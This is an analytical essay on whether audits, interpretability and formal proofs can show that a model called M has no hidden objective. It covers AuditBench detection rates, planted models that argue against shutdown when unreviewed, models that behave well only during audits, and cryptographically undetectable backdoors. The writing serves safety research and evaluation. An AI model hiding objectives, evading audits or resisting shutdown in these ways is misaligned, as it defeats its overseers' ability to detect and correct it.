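If one run misses 64.5% of hidden behaviours, 16 runs would all miss with a probability of $0.645^{16} \approx 0.0009$ only if the runs were independent. Under that assumption, finding nothing in 16 runs would lower a 10% prior to about 0.01%, and the company would seem to have met the 0.1% target with the weakest search in the table that covers all the models.

The runs are not independent, because whatever makes a behaviour hard to find in one run makes it hard to find in the next. The chat-only agent identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but on one of the models that express scepticism about AI regulation, it succeeded in only 1 of 16. The 35.5% average combines models the agent nearly always gets right with models it nearly always gets wrong.

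A made-up mixture with the same average shows how much this matters. Let the agent find 35% of hidden behaviours in 95% of runs, and the other 65% in only 3.5% of runs. The chance that all 16 runs miss is now

$$0.35 \times 0.05^{16} + 0.65 \times 0.965^{16} \approx 0.37$$

If the prior probability of a hidden objective is 10%, one null result lowers it to 6.7%, and 16 null results lower it to about 3.9%. The 15 extra runs help, but much less than they would if the runs were independent. They can also add false alarms. If each run independently has a 5% chance of raising one, 16 runs will raise at least one about 56% of the time.

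Varying the search helps more than repeating it. Sheshadri and colleagues gave the agent transcripts from Petri, a separate tool that tests a model in long simulated conversations. The agent's overall success rate fell slightly, to 30.9%, but it found different things. It identified the model's habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but identified animal welfare in 37, down from 60. Running both searches would probably find more than running either one twice. The company should still measure the detection rate of the combination on planted models, because multiplying the two miss rates would again assume that the searches miss independently.

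The number of runs also makes the detection rate look more certain than it is. Each AuditBench figure that combines all models is based on 896 runs, but those runs cover only 14 behaviours. The effective sample size for predicting success on a new behaviour is therefore much closer to 14 than to 896.

### Planted models may be easier or harder than M

A detection rate measured on models with deliberately planted hidden objectives applies to the model being investigated only if they resemble it in the ways that affect the search. The way researchers build these test models may make them different.

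A model might barely show its planted behaviour, so a search that failed to find it would count as a miss even though there was little to find. Before Kane and colleagues tested their method on smaller AuditBench models, based on Qwen3-14B, they used preregistered criteria to filter out models that did not show the behaviour clearly enough, which left seven.

The training might also damage the model in other ways. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, argue that researchers should check the model's general knowledge, its conversational ability and the naturalness of its reasoning and activations, as well as how often the behaviour appears. They list the 2025 game and AuditBench as having reported only how often the behaviour appears. The current version of AuditBench does include a spot check of three models, which on average kept 95.4% of the original model's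 performance on instruction-following tests.

To see whether such damage matters, Wang and colleagues took 80 released models, each with a hidden decision rule, and retrained them with a gentler method. The released versions had kept 85.7% of the original model's score for conversation and 46.7% for natural reasoning. The logit lens, a tool that reads likely next words out of a model's middle layers, improved most at recovering the hidden rule in the models whose general abilities improved most with retraining. In a second collection of 19 models, the logit lens's success correlated at 0.76 with the models' general knowledge. These correlations don't prove that damage causes the misses, but they suggest that a search with this tool could work better on an undamaged model like M than on damaged planted models.

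The bias can also go the other way. In the second collection, training on documents left traces of the planted behaviour in the activations even on unrelated text. A tool that picks up such traces would score well on planted models but could fail on M, whose training was much broader. Sheshadri and colleagues raise the same concern about their own models. Wang and colleagues recommend planting behaviours by training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, then moving the weights part of the way back towards the original model. The company can reduce both problems this way, but it can't eliminate them, because it doesn't know what a hidden objective in M would look like.

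Hidden behaviours that depend on a trigger are a separate problem. Kane and colleagues trained five models that misbehave only when their instructions indicate that nobody will review the answers. One, for example, then argues against its own shutdown. They tried ten ways to draw out the hidden behaviour, with 100 answers for each. The planted models showed it about as often as the clean ones, so a null result from these ten attacks would have been almost no evidence that a model was clean. The worry about M is similar, because it might misbehave only when its monitor isn't working.

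Kane and colleagues avoided this problem by training the models. They fine-tuned a random 5% or so of each model's weights on blatant examples of the behaviour, without the trigger, and the models that already had the behaviour learned it faster than the clean ones did. The company could try this for each outcome on its list, but the method needs examples of the behaviour, so it can't find an outcome that nobody listed. Kane and colleagues also say they have not established how often it misses or raises false alarms.

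### A model that tries not to be found

The AuditBench models have learned to deny their behaviour when asked, but they still show it in the relevant situations. A capable model with a hidden objective might instead recognise the audit and behave well until it ends. Prasanna and colleagues say that no existing model with a planted behaviour reliably evades audits strategically. So nobody can currently measure how often an audit would detect such a model, which is the kind the company should worry about most.

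The hardest AuditBench models don't fill this gap. When Prasanna and colleagues repeated their experiment with KTO-trained teachers, the teachers confessed in 0.3% of answers and the students in only 7%. The researchers think the models probably no longer held much information about their own behaviour, although KTO may instead have trained them to conceal it better. A tool that translates activations into text identified the behaviour in 32–41% of cases for models with the milder training, but in only 5–6% for KTO models.

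They also point out that models trained on transcripts could rarely describe their behaviour even before anyone taught them to hide it. If this is right, the hardest group in AuditBench may be hard partly because these models have little self-knowledge to reveal. A model that deliberately pursued an objective would presumably represent it internally, which might make the objective easier to detect from the model's activations but harder to detect from its behaviour. The 22.2% is not a worst case for searches of either activations or behaviour.

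Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, analyses what an audit shows when its detection rate is unknown. Observed alignment is what the usual evaluation reports. Audited alignment also counts the failures that an extra audit uncovers, and true alignment counts every failure, including those nobody has found. In Canale's simple model, developers have found and corrected $C$ failures, $U$ failures remain unseen, and the audit uncovers $X$ of these. Then

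$$\text{audited} = \frac{C}{C+X} \;\ge\; \frac{C}{C+U} = \text{true}$$

because $X$ cannot exceed $U$ if the audit raises no false alarms. With 90 corrected failures and 10 unseen ones, observed alignment is 100% and true alignment is 90%. An audit that detects 60% of unseen failures would typically find 6, which gives 94%. If auditors know the rate, they can divide 6 by 0.6, estimate that there were 10 and arrive at 90%. If they don't know it, they can say only that true alignment is at most 94%.

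For a null result, $X$ is 0, so audited alignment is 100% and the upper bound on true alignment is also 100%, which is uninformative. The correction doesn't change this, because zero divided by any detection rate is still zero. A null result can lower the probability of a hidden objective only with an assumption about the detection rate, as in the formula with $d$ and $f$. Canale recommends measuring that rate on planted failures and stating in the report that these may be easier to find than natural ones.

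Cryptographers have described backdoors that no efficient test can detect. Suppose there is a 10% chance that M's hidden objective, if it has one, is of a kind the search would never find, because M conceals it well or because nobody thought to plant anything similar. Even if the search finds every other kind and never raises a false alarm, a null result lowers a 10% prior probability that M has a hidden objective only to 1.1%. To reach 0.1%, the company would have to be more than 99% sure that the search would find whatever objective M might have. No score on planted models can establish that by itself, because the doubt is about models unlike those in the test.

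The company can still publish a useful entry for M. With invented numbers, it might read: "The search found none of the listed objectives. In tests, it found the planted objective in 24 of 40 models, including 2 of the 10 where we worked hardest to hide it. It raised false alarms on 2 of 20 clean models. We have no detection rate for models that recognise an audit and change their behaviour." Finding nothing then has a likelihood ratio of 0.44 based on all 40 models, or 0.89 based on the 10 with well-hidden objectives. A reader who started with a 10% probability that M had a hidden objective would lower it to about 5% if M resembles the full set, or about 9% if it resembles the 10. If M resembles neither group, the reader can't calculate a new probability from these results.

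## Why inspecting the weights does not settle absence either

Most of the searches described so far question a model and judge its answers. If such a search is weak, the company could instead examine M's weights, the numbers that determine everything M computes. If M has an objective that affects its behaviour, the weights must encode it somehow. But finding it is hard, and some backdoors provably cannot be found in a reasonable amount of time.

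### A backdoor that needs a signature

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm wants to sell applicants instructions for changing a few digits of their application so that the model approves it. The bank will test the model first, so the firm has to hide that the model can be manipulated this way.

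It can do so with a digital signature, which involves two keys. Whoever holds the secret key can compute a valid signature for any message. Anyone with the public key can check a signature, but cannot feasibly produce one. The backdoor then works as follows:

1. The firm treats part of each application as a message and some unimportant digits as a possible signature.
2. It adds a circuit to the model that checks the signature with the public key.
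3. If the check fails, the model gives its normal answer. If it succeeds, the circuit replaces the answer with whatever the firm wants.
4. For a paying customer, the firm computes the right signature and writes it into the unimportant digits.

Ordinary applications practically never pass the check. If each message has one valid 256-bit signature, a random string is valid with probability about 1 in $10^{77}$. More testing doesn't help the bank. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm without the secret key can find a single input on which the original and backdoored models differ, even if it can read the backdoored model's weights. The proof assumes only that one-way functions (easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) exist. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

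So a model can contain a violation that no red team will reproduce. An inspector might still notice the circuit, because this construction does not hide it and there is no good reason for a loan model to check signatures. Further training might not remove it. The 2022 paper shows how to rebuild any network, at a similar size and with one extra layer, so that it computes the same function but gradient descent (the usual training method) does not change its weights.

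### Hiding it from someone who reads the weights

A separate construction in the same paper hides the backdoor from an inspector who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a much simpler kind of model, a network with one hidden layer:

$$h(x) = \text{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)\Big)$$

The numbers in each $g_i$ come from a random number generator and stay fixed, while training sets only the weights $w_i$. A malicious trainer follows the same procedure but rigs the random numbers so that, for a secret vector $k$, each product $g_i \cdot k$ is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $k$ to any input then shifts the angle in every cosine by about half a turn, which changes the sign of every term and so reverses the decision. For example, the cosine of 0.1 of a turn is 0.81, and the cosine of 0.6 of a turn is −0.81.

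The rigged numbers look like ordinary random ones to an inspector. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an efficient method of telling them apart would also solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard and use to build quantum-resistant encryption. A second version of the backdoor, for networks with a different activation function, relies on the difficulty of finding a faint pattern in noisy data.

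This backdoor has two weaknesses. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can get the key by subtracting one from the other. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, also point out that someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the lattice-based version better than the key does.

The proof is also far from covering language models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the proof requires a network with a single hidden layer and weights drawn from a known random distribution, which defines what a clean model looks like. Nobody has a formula for the distribution of a pretrained model's weights. Another line of work covers language models by using indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart two that behave identically.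 But this is impractical for now, and Bogdanov and colleagues note that even the clean models in that work must contain scrambled circuits.

Their own 2026 result covers deep networks under three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses $n$ numbers into $m$, the later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range. The key is a vector $z$ such that the network gives almost the same output for $x$ and $x+z$, although the two inputs may look quite different. A trainer could use $z$ to make a system treat as harmless an input that it should flag.

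The guarantee here is statistical, so it holds even against an inspector with unlimited computing power. For any inspection, the probability of passing differs between honest and backdoored models by at most roughly $\sqrt{m/n}$. If this bound is 0.1, an inspection that passes 95% of honest models must also pass at least 85% of backdoored ones. The likelihood ratio of a pass (backdoored to honest) is then at least 0.89, so a pass lowers a 10% prior probability of a backdoor to no less than about 9%.

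Honestly trained models of this type also contain such pairs of inputs, but nobody can find them efficiently. The trainer of a backdoored model knows where its pairs are. In this case, whether a model has a backdoor depends mostly on what its trainer knows, so it's not surprising that the weights don't reveal it.

M is presumably a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, and training normally changes all of a transformer's layers, so M doesn't meet the first condition. None of these proofs shows that M could hide a backdoor from every practical inspection, but they do rule out a general argument that reading the weights is always enough.

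### Does it matter if nobody planted anything?

These constructions all require someone to choose a secret and build the model around it. That threat is realistic for a bank that buys a model from a supplier, but less so for a company that trains its own model and worries about an objective it never intended.

Such a company can also check the training process instead of the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply the random numbers, or that several servers generate them jointly so that no single dishonest server can rig them. The trainer would then prove that it ran the agreed algorithm. Others could check the proof, though producing it takes considerably more work than the training itself. The proof would show that nobody had tampered with the training, but M could still have picked up a bad objective from an honest run.

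*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who influences training only through the labels on examples, such as by marking which inputs should trigger bad behaviour. This attacker cannot install a trigger rule that is too hard for a defender to learn by running the same training procedure on equally many labelled examples. If the model learns the rule from the attacker's examples, a defender with as many examples can use that procedure to train a model that recognises triggers about as well as the attacker's does.

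Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker and defender succeeded together. When the secret was a key that made the rule cryptographically hard, both did no better than chance.

This is somewhat reassuring about accidental objectives, because a model that learns from examples probably won't learn a cryptographically hard trigger by accident. But the defender in Kaneko's argument already has examples of the trigger, perhaps from an earlier incident. The company needs to detect whether a backdoor exists, and Kaneko says the result is about reconstructing the rule and does not cover detection.

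The argument may not hold for very capable models. A model that already understands cryptography could decide to behave well until it sees, for example, the prime factors of a published number that nobody can currently factor. Testers could not fake that event. The model would have reached this plan by reasoning, without training examples of the trigger, so Kaneko's theorem would not obviously apply. This is only a thought experiment, but it makes "nobody planted anything" a weaker reply for models that can plan.

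### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, describe a defence that works even when detection is impossible. They compare it to removing germs by handwashing without first checking for them.

The simplest example is a program $P$ that adds and subtracts numbers modulo $n$ (so that totals wrap round after $n-1$) but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add $x$ and $y$ without asking $P$ for $x+y$ directly, a user can choose a random number $u$, ask $P$ for $x+u$ and $y-u$, and then ask it to add the two results. With $n=100$, $x=37$, $y=25$ and $u=80$, the intermediate answers are 17 and 45, which add up to 62. Each attempt makes three calls to $P$, so it fails at most about 45% of the time. Repeating it with new random numbers and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely.

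An attacker who had corrupted the answer for one chosen pair would gain nothing, since the defender never asks about that pair. But the method depends on knowing how answers to different questions fit together. The 2024 paper extends it to tasks where the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain simple Boolean functions, and shows that any such defence needs some assumptions about the task. It's hard to see an equivalent for M, because "Fix this bug" doesn't break down into random, unrelated coding tasks whose answers combine into the fix.

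A simpler defence adds noise to the input and averages the model's answers. This can cancel a backdoor that relies on small changes to the input. According to the 2022 paper, it fails if the attacker can make changes larger than the noise. The 2024 paper adds that an attacker could corrupt the answers for all inputs near a chosen one.

The company could also try to recognise a trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues model this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024). An attacker chooses a function, then receives a randomly chosen trigger and must change the function's output on that trigger while changing it on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall. The defender sees either the original function with a random input or the changed function with its trigger, and must tell which.

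With unlimited computing power, the defender wins almost every time if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. The VC dimension measures the flexibility of a class of functions as the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. The defender draws random inputs, labels them with the suspect function, fits a new function to them and compares the two functions on the input in question. The random inputs rarely include any that the attacker changed, so the new function usually lacks the backdoor. The defender repeats the procedure and takes a vote. Rarer triggers therefore help the defender, whereas in ordinary testing rarer failures make a clean result less informative.

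But fitting those new functions may take far too long. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence exists for a class of functions whenever those functions can be learned efficiently from examples. They also show that if indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist, there is no efficient defence for the class of all reasonably sized circuits. Large networks can imitate such circuits, so no efficient defence is likely to work for every network.

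For some classes of functions, the defender has an easier defence, which is to examine how the function works. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes/no questions, and a backdoor that affects very few inputs needs a long series to single them out. For random inputs, the defender only has to check whether the path to the answer is suspiciously long. Something similar might be possible for trained networks, but nobody has proved it.

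Even a perfect defence of this kind would only tell the company whether a particular task triggers a backdoor in M. That would be useful in deployment, but it would not support the claim that M has no backdoor. The game also assumes that the trigger is random, because attackers who could choose it could too easily insert an undetectable backdoor.

### "The Alignment Trap"

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) takes this style of argument much further and claims that aligning AI through machine learning is logically impossible. It presents five "pillars of impossibility", but several of its proofs have serious problems, and the sound ones show less about trained models than the paper suggests.

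One of the sounder results is that checking whether a policy is safe on every input is coNP-complete. For any logical formula, one can build a policy that acts safely exactly when the formula is true. The policy is safe on every input only if the formula is always true, and computer scientists know of no efficient way to check that in general. So there is probably no efficient method that works for every possible policy. But the result concerns the hardest cases, which Yao built by hand, and it does not show that trained models are among them.

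Yao replies that the worst case is what matters, because a capable AI with bad objectives would seek out the edge cases where safeguards fail. That is a fair reason not to rely on average behaviour. But Yao assumes that M has bad objectives, and the company is still trying to find out whether it does.

Another claimed theorem is that some backdoors survive any alignment technique and remain infeasible to detect. The example is a policy that causes a catastrophe whenever the first bit of a pseudorandom function is 1, which happens on about half of all inputs. Nobody without the key can predict which inputs those are, but anyone who can run the policy can detect the backdoor, because the chance that twenty random tests all come out safe is about one in a million. A trigger as rare as a valid signature would fix the example, which would then closely resemble the 2022 construction.

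The geometric argument also fails. Yao claims that the policies with at least a certain margin of safety have "measure zero", meaning that a randomly chosen policy has no chance of being one of them. Yao's proof is that a small change to the weights can always push the margin below the required level. But Yao also says that the margin changes continuously with the weights, so if a policy has twice the required margin, all sufficiently small changes leave it safe. The safe policies around it form a region that does not have measure zero.

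To extend this from perfect safety to policies with a small failure rate, Yao needs the set of policies that fail at most, say, 1% of the time to lie inside the set that fail at most 0.1% of the time, but the 0.1% set lies inside the 1% set. The paper's own simulation also contradicts the claim, because 0.372% of 50,000 random policies (about 186) were below its hazard threshold, and a set of measure zero should have produced none.

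Yao is right that a policy can pass any finite set of tests and still fail on some other input. Whether training is likely to produce such a policy is an empirical question, and the paper has no experiments on trained networks that would help answer it.

### Listing everything the model represents

In practice, the company's main difficulty is understanding what the weights do. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic suggested an ambitious solution called enumerative safety. They wanted to list all the features a network uses, so that they could rule out certain behaviour in general instead of one input at a time. If none of M's features had anything to do with deceiving its developers, the company would have a strong argument that M does not deceive them.

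This needs a complete list, correct labels and some assurance that M can't build dangerous behaviour from harmless features.

A network seems to represent far more features than it has neurons, so it is hard to find them all. Sparse autoencoders separate these features by learning a large dictionary of them and describing each activation with only a few. Reconstruction error is the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reproduce.

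In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. The dictionaries' reconstructions left up to 35% of the variance in the model's activations unexplained. The model could name all the London boroughs, but the largest dictionary had identifiable features for only about 60% of them. In the same year, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4. When they replaced the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

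These are old models, and better dictionaries may leave less error, but a small average error wouldn't establish absence. If M considered sabotage in 1 task out of 100,000 and the dictionary completely missed the activations from that task, the average share of variance explained would fall by only about 0.001 percentage points.

A dictionary also learns only from the activations that researchers collect. If nobody has the secret key to a signature backdoor, the network never represents "this signature is valid" during collection, so the dictionary can't learn that feature. The circuit that checks signatures still runs on ordinary inputs and might leave some unexplained activity, but an inspector could draw a conclusion from it only after explaining nearly all the other activity.

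Labels can be wrong or too vague. In 2025, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported that dictionary features were worse than a simple probe (a classifier trained directly on activations) at detecting harmful requests in unfamiliar data. But training a probe requires labelled examples of what it should detect. The company could use one to look for the outcomes on its list, but not for objectives that nobody had thought of.

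### Anthropic's sketch of a safety case

In 2024, Anthropic sketched a possible interpretability-based safety case for a model capable of sabotage, using entirely hypothetical evidence. The case rests on the claim that dangerous reasoning would set off an alarm with high probability. It does not require a complete list of features or assume that the features truly describe how the model works.

The developers train dictionaries on every layer. They list concepts related to sabotage, such as deception and secret agendas, and use a weaker, trusted model to find features that match. They also prompt or steer the model to misbehave and see which features activate. Then they sort the features by how worrying they are. If a high-concern feature activates during deployment, the system ends the session. If that happens more than a handful of times, the developers withdraw the model.

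To check whether a model behaves well only during tests, the researchers steer features related to truth so that the model believes either that it is in a test or that nobody is watching. If it behaves the same way in both cases, that counts as evidence that it isn't adapting to tests. They never use any of the features in training, because the model could then learn to suppress them.

Next, the developers try the whole procedure on three planted-behaviour models. In the optimistic scenario, the alarm features are active every time one of these models misbehaves, stay silent in harmless situations, and prevent the misbehaviour when they are switched off. This would be a useful result, but a procedure that catches only 37% of such models would still catch all three about one time in twenty.

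The sketch also tries to estimate how complete the dictionary must be. The developers measure how many training examples it takes to plant a backdoor, and how many examples of a feature the dictionary needs to learn it. With invented numbers, if a backdoor takes 200 documents and the dictionary needs 50 examples, the dictionary should be trained on at least a quarter of the model's training data, and somewhat more to allow for chance. The backdoor is the benchmark because natural misalignment would probably need more examples. Anthropic admits that missing features still seem "hard to deal with" and that the experiment might require an impractical amount of data.

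It lists other gaps. There may be no set of features that reliably separates dangerous thoughts from harmless ones. For example, a feature for intending harm might be active when the model writes about Voldemort. A feature's meaning could change during a long task. Steering might produce activations so unusual that the model detects something is wrong. The weaker model may fail to interpret the subtlest features, and a model strong enough to label them might be strong enough to undermine the check.

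Anthropic also concedes in the sketch that danger may lie in the circuits that connect features, so two features that are harmless separately could be dangerous in combination. Checking every connection would be a much larger job than checking every feature. Models with planted misalignment may also not resemble naturally misaligned ones, a problem that also limits detection rates for behavioural searches. Anthropic concludes that none of its sketches fully deals with the risk of sabotage.

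### How reliable does it need to be?

In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *The Urgency of Interpretability*, which set a goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. The following month, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that interpretability is unlikely to produce highly reliable checks on systems much more capable than people. Current methods are noisy and leave errors, researchers seldom have a correct answer to compare their explanations with, and it is very hard to show that an explanation leaves out nothing important.

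Nanda doesn't think testing behaviour is reliable either, because a capable model could fake good behaviour. He recommends using interpretability as one of several layers of defence, since each might catch something the others miss.

Much of this is compatible with the goal of detecting most problems. A tool that finds 90% of hidden objectives with few false alarms would be extremely useful for deciding what to investigate. The disagreement matters more to someone who wants to use interpretability to prove that a problem is absent, and for that use Nanda's argument seems right about current methods.

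A stronger reply is that activations are harder for a model to fake than answers. Anthropic's sketch relies on this in keeping features out of training, because a model that had never received feedback about them would need extraordinary abilities to hide from them. This seems plausible, but it only addresses deliberate evasion, and a dictionary can also miss an objective that M isn't trying to hide.

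Inspection adds less to a behavioural search the more often the two miss the same models. The evidence so far is not encouraging, since no tool in AuditBench, including the sparse autoencoder, clearly beat plain conversation on the hardest models. The company can test the combination on models with planted behaviours, as it would for two behavioural searches.

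## Claims about every input: a proof, or a measured rate

The company also wants to claim that M commits no violations on any task an employee can submit. It can't run M on all of them, since even the 20-token prompts in the earlier example number $10^{100}$, and M's tasks can include whole codebases. The company must either look for a proof that covers every input without running each one, or test M on a sample of tasks and claim only that violations are rarer than a stated rate.

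### Proofs about networks

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved properties of 45 small networks from an early prototype of a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes the speed and course of the aircraft and of a nearby intruder, and recommends whether to turn. One proven property is that a network always reports "clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away. Testing could not have established this, because speeds and distances vary continuously.

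Each network contains 300 ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. If we knew which units were returning zero, the rest of the network would be linear arithmetic, and a standard algorithm could check whether any input violates the property. But 300 units allow $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $10^{90}$. Reluplex temporarily allows values that break the ReLU rule while it searches for a violating input. It then corrects these values one unit at a time, and splits the problem into two cases only when necessary. The search either returns a violating input or reaches a contradiction in every case, which proves that none exists.

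Katz and colleagues also show that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast on every network. Reluplex did well because it could ignore many of the units. The networks it checked were about ten times larger than any earlier methods could handle, but tiny compared with a language model. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which extends Reluplex to a type of network common in image recognition, cites the aircraft result as a sign of the method's potential for real-world networks.

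In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked out how a small transformer does its task, then used that explanation to shorten the proof of its performance. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are $64^4$ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million.

Each proof has two parts. People write a mathematical argument that a calculation, applied to the weights of any model of this type, never returns more than the model's true accuracy. A computer then runs the calculation on one model's weights, and the result is a guaranteed minimum for that model's accuracy. Others can check the argument and rerun the calculation, so the proof is an evidence artifact.

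The most obvious calculation is to run the model on every list. Gross and colleagues used what they knew about the mechanism to find one that takes less compute. The models give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copy what they attend to, so they nearly always output the largest number. Attention takes a weighted average, so a mixture of smaller numbers can't push the model toward a wrong answer more than the worst of them could alone. For the list 5, 12, 60, 30, they only need to check lists made of 60, the final 30 and copies of either 5 or 12. If the model gets all of those right, it also gets the original right. This leaves roughly $64^3$ combinations to check instead of $64^4$.

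| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every list | $2^{47}$ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | $2^{25}$ (34 million) | 95.31% |
| Rely on more of the explanation | $2^{21}$ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Similar, with a cruder estimate of one part's errors | $2^{21}$ (2 million) | 0.0003% |

The shorter proofs give lower guarantees because they must assume the worst about whatever they don't examine. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes such proofs as a way to assess any explanation of how a network works, since a more faithful explanation allows a tighter guarantee or a shorter proof. In the earlier flattery example, a steering script returned good results for a partial explanation. A proof built on a partial explanation would probably give a visibly poor bound, so others could rerun part of the warrant.

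Each of these proofs guarantees a minimum accuracy rate. A guarantee of 95.31% allows errors on up to 787,000 lists. No valid proof could rule out errors entirely, because the average model makes them on about 13,000 lists. A test on a few thousand random lists would typically support a figure above 99%, but with a small chance that the sample was misleading.

Understanding how a model works could greatly reduce the computation needed for a proof. If the calculation for combinations of three numbers worked for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and prompts of 20 tokens, it would take about $10^{18}$ operations, which an AI company could easily run. But M does far more than pick the largest number, and nobody has a comparable explanation of how it works. The models in the study also lacked the MLP layers found in ordinary transformers.

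Gross and colleagues think the main obstacle is unexplained leftover error. When they simplified several parts of a model separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, they had to allow for orders of magnitude more error than actually occurred, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful. For example, if an error could at worst double in each layer of a hypothetical 80-layer model, a proof would have to allow for it growing by a factor of $10^{24}$. The errors may cancel in practice, but Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation why. They suggest that researchers might have to settle for arguments about typical errors, which would not prove a claim about every input.

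### Does Rice's theorem rule out a proof?

Several papers argue that verifying alignment is impossible in general because of Rice's theorem (1953). The theorem applies to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has such a property.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) explains the intuition for why a perfect alignment verifier can't exist. Suppose one did. Somebody could then write a program that runs the verifier on the program's own code, misbehaves if the answer is "aligned", and behaves well if it is "misaligned". The verifier would be wrong about that program whichever answer it gave.

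This doesn't show that the company can't verify M, because the argument relies on a program built to contradict the verifier. A practical verifier could answer "don't know" in such cases, and the company could refuse to deploy anything that gets this answer. Melo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and recommend building AI from components with proven properties instead of trying to verify an arbitrary system afterwards.

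The theorem also does not apply to M's network by itself. The network has fixed weights and a maximum input length, so the number of possible inputs is finite. Melo and colleagues point out that someone could in principle check all $2^L$ inputs of $L$ bits. The problem is therefore decidable, but a 20-token prompt takes about 332 bits, and the company already knew that checking every input would take far too long.

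M is an agent, though, which makes a proof harder. The software around the network runs it repeatedly, feeding back the result of each action, and M can save files and run programs it has written. Melo and colleagues note that such a loop might never stop, even though each run of the network does. If M also had unlimited memory, it could carry out any computation, and Rice's theorem would apply to such agents. The company can make the problem finite again by limiting M's steps and memory. But even one megabit of memory has $2^{1,000,000}$ possible states, and a proof would also have to cover the programs M writes and the web pages it opens.

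Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that making the problem finite helps only if the system stays the same. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a fixed, finite system could in principle be verified, although this may be intractable. But a general AI might rewrite itself, and no algorithm can determine for every such system whether it will still be safe after its next change. The proof applies Rice's theorem again, this time to the property of staying safe after a modification. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behavior has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate.

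That seems too strong as practical advice, because the theorem again concerns arbitrary systems. A company might be able to prove that a particular kind of update is harmless, or could verify each new version before using it. For M, the result mainly supports a condition already in the company's claim, that the claim expires when someone retrains M or changes its tools.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) adds results about more restricted systems. For example, checking simple properties of a simplified type of transformer is EXPSPACE-complete, so in the worst case the memory needed can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Großmann acknowledges that such results don't make every restricted system hard to verify, but argues that the worst case is the right standard for anyone who wants a general guarantee. That standard is reasonable, but the results,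 like Yao's similar one, leave open whether a short proof exists for M. The bigger problem for now is that nobody understands M well enough to write one.

### A proof needs a definition of harm

Even with unlimited computing power to run M on every input, a company would need a rule that a computer could apply to decide which outputs are violations. This was easy for the aircraft networks, because the researchers could write the rule as inequalities between numbers. There is no such formula for "M covertly works towards an outcome that nobody at the company asked for". Melo and colleagues call the rule a judge function. Their argument assumes that someone has already written it, and they admit that defining it is the main difficulty in practice.

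In one of their proposals, software checks every output of a model with the judge function and replaces any that it rejects with a harmless default. A proof of only a few lines, however large the model is, shows that the combined system never produces an output that the judge rejects. But if the judge is another language model, the proof shows only that this second model doesn't reject any of the system's outputs. The judge could miss a planted bug, and the proof would still be correct.

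Whether an output is harmful can also depend on facts nobody knows yet. Großmann imagines an AI system that helps a drug company optimise a protein interaction. The help seems harmless until a new pathogen turns out to rely on a closely related interaction. A rule written in advance and based only on the system's inputs and outputs would probably have allowed the help.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that a proof about safety-critical software applies to a formal description of the product and its environment, which may differ from the real product and environment. Gross and colleagues faced a small case of this problem because their argument assumes exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers. People and proof-writing software can also make mistakes.

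Proofs about the software around M are probably more useful. Littlewood and Strigini mention proving that a system will produce a given output only if two modules agree. The company could similarly try to prove that its tools never merge M's code without the monitor's approval. "Merge" and "approval" are much easier to define formally than "sabotage". The proof would not show that the monitor approves only good code.

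### What a clean sample supports

Without a proof, the company can measure. Suppose it runs M on $n$ tasks, drawn at random from the work that employees actually submit, and finds no violations. If M's true violation rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% bound is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

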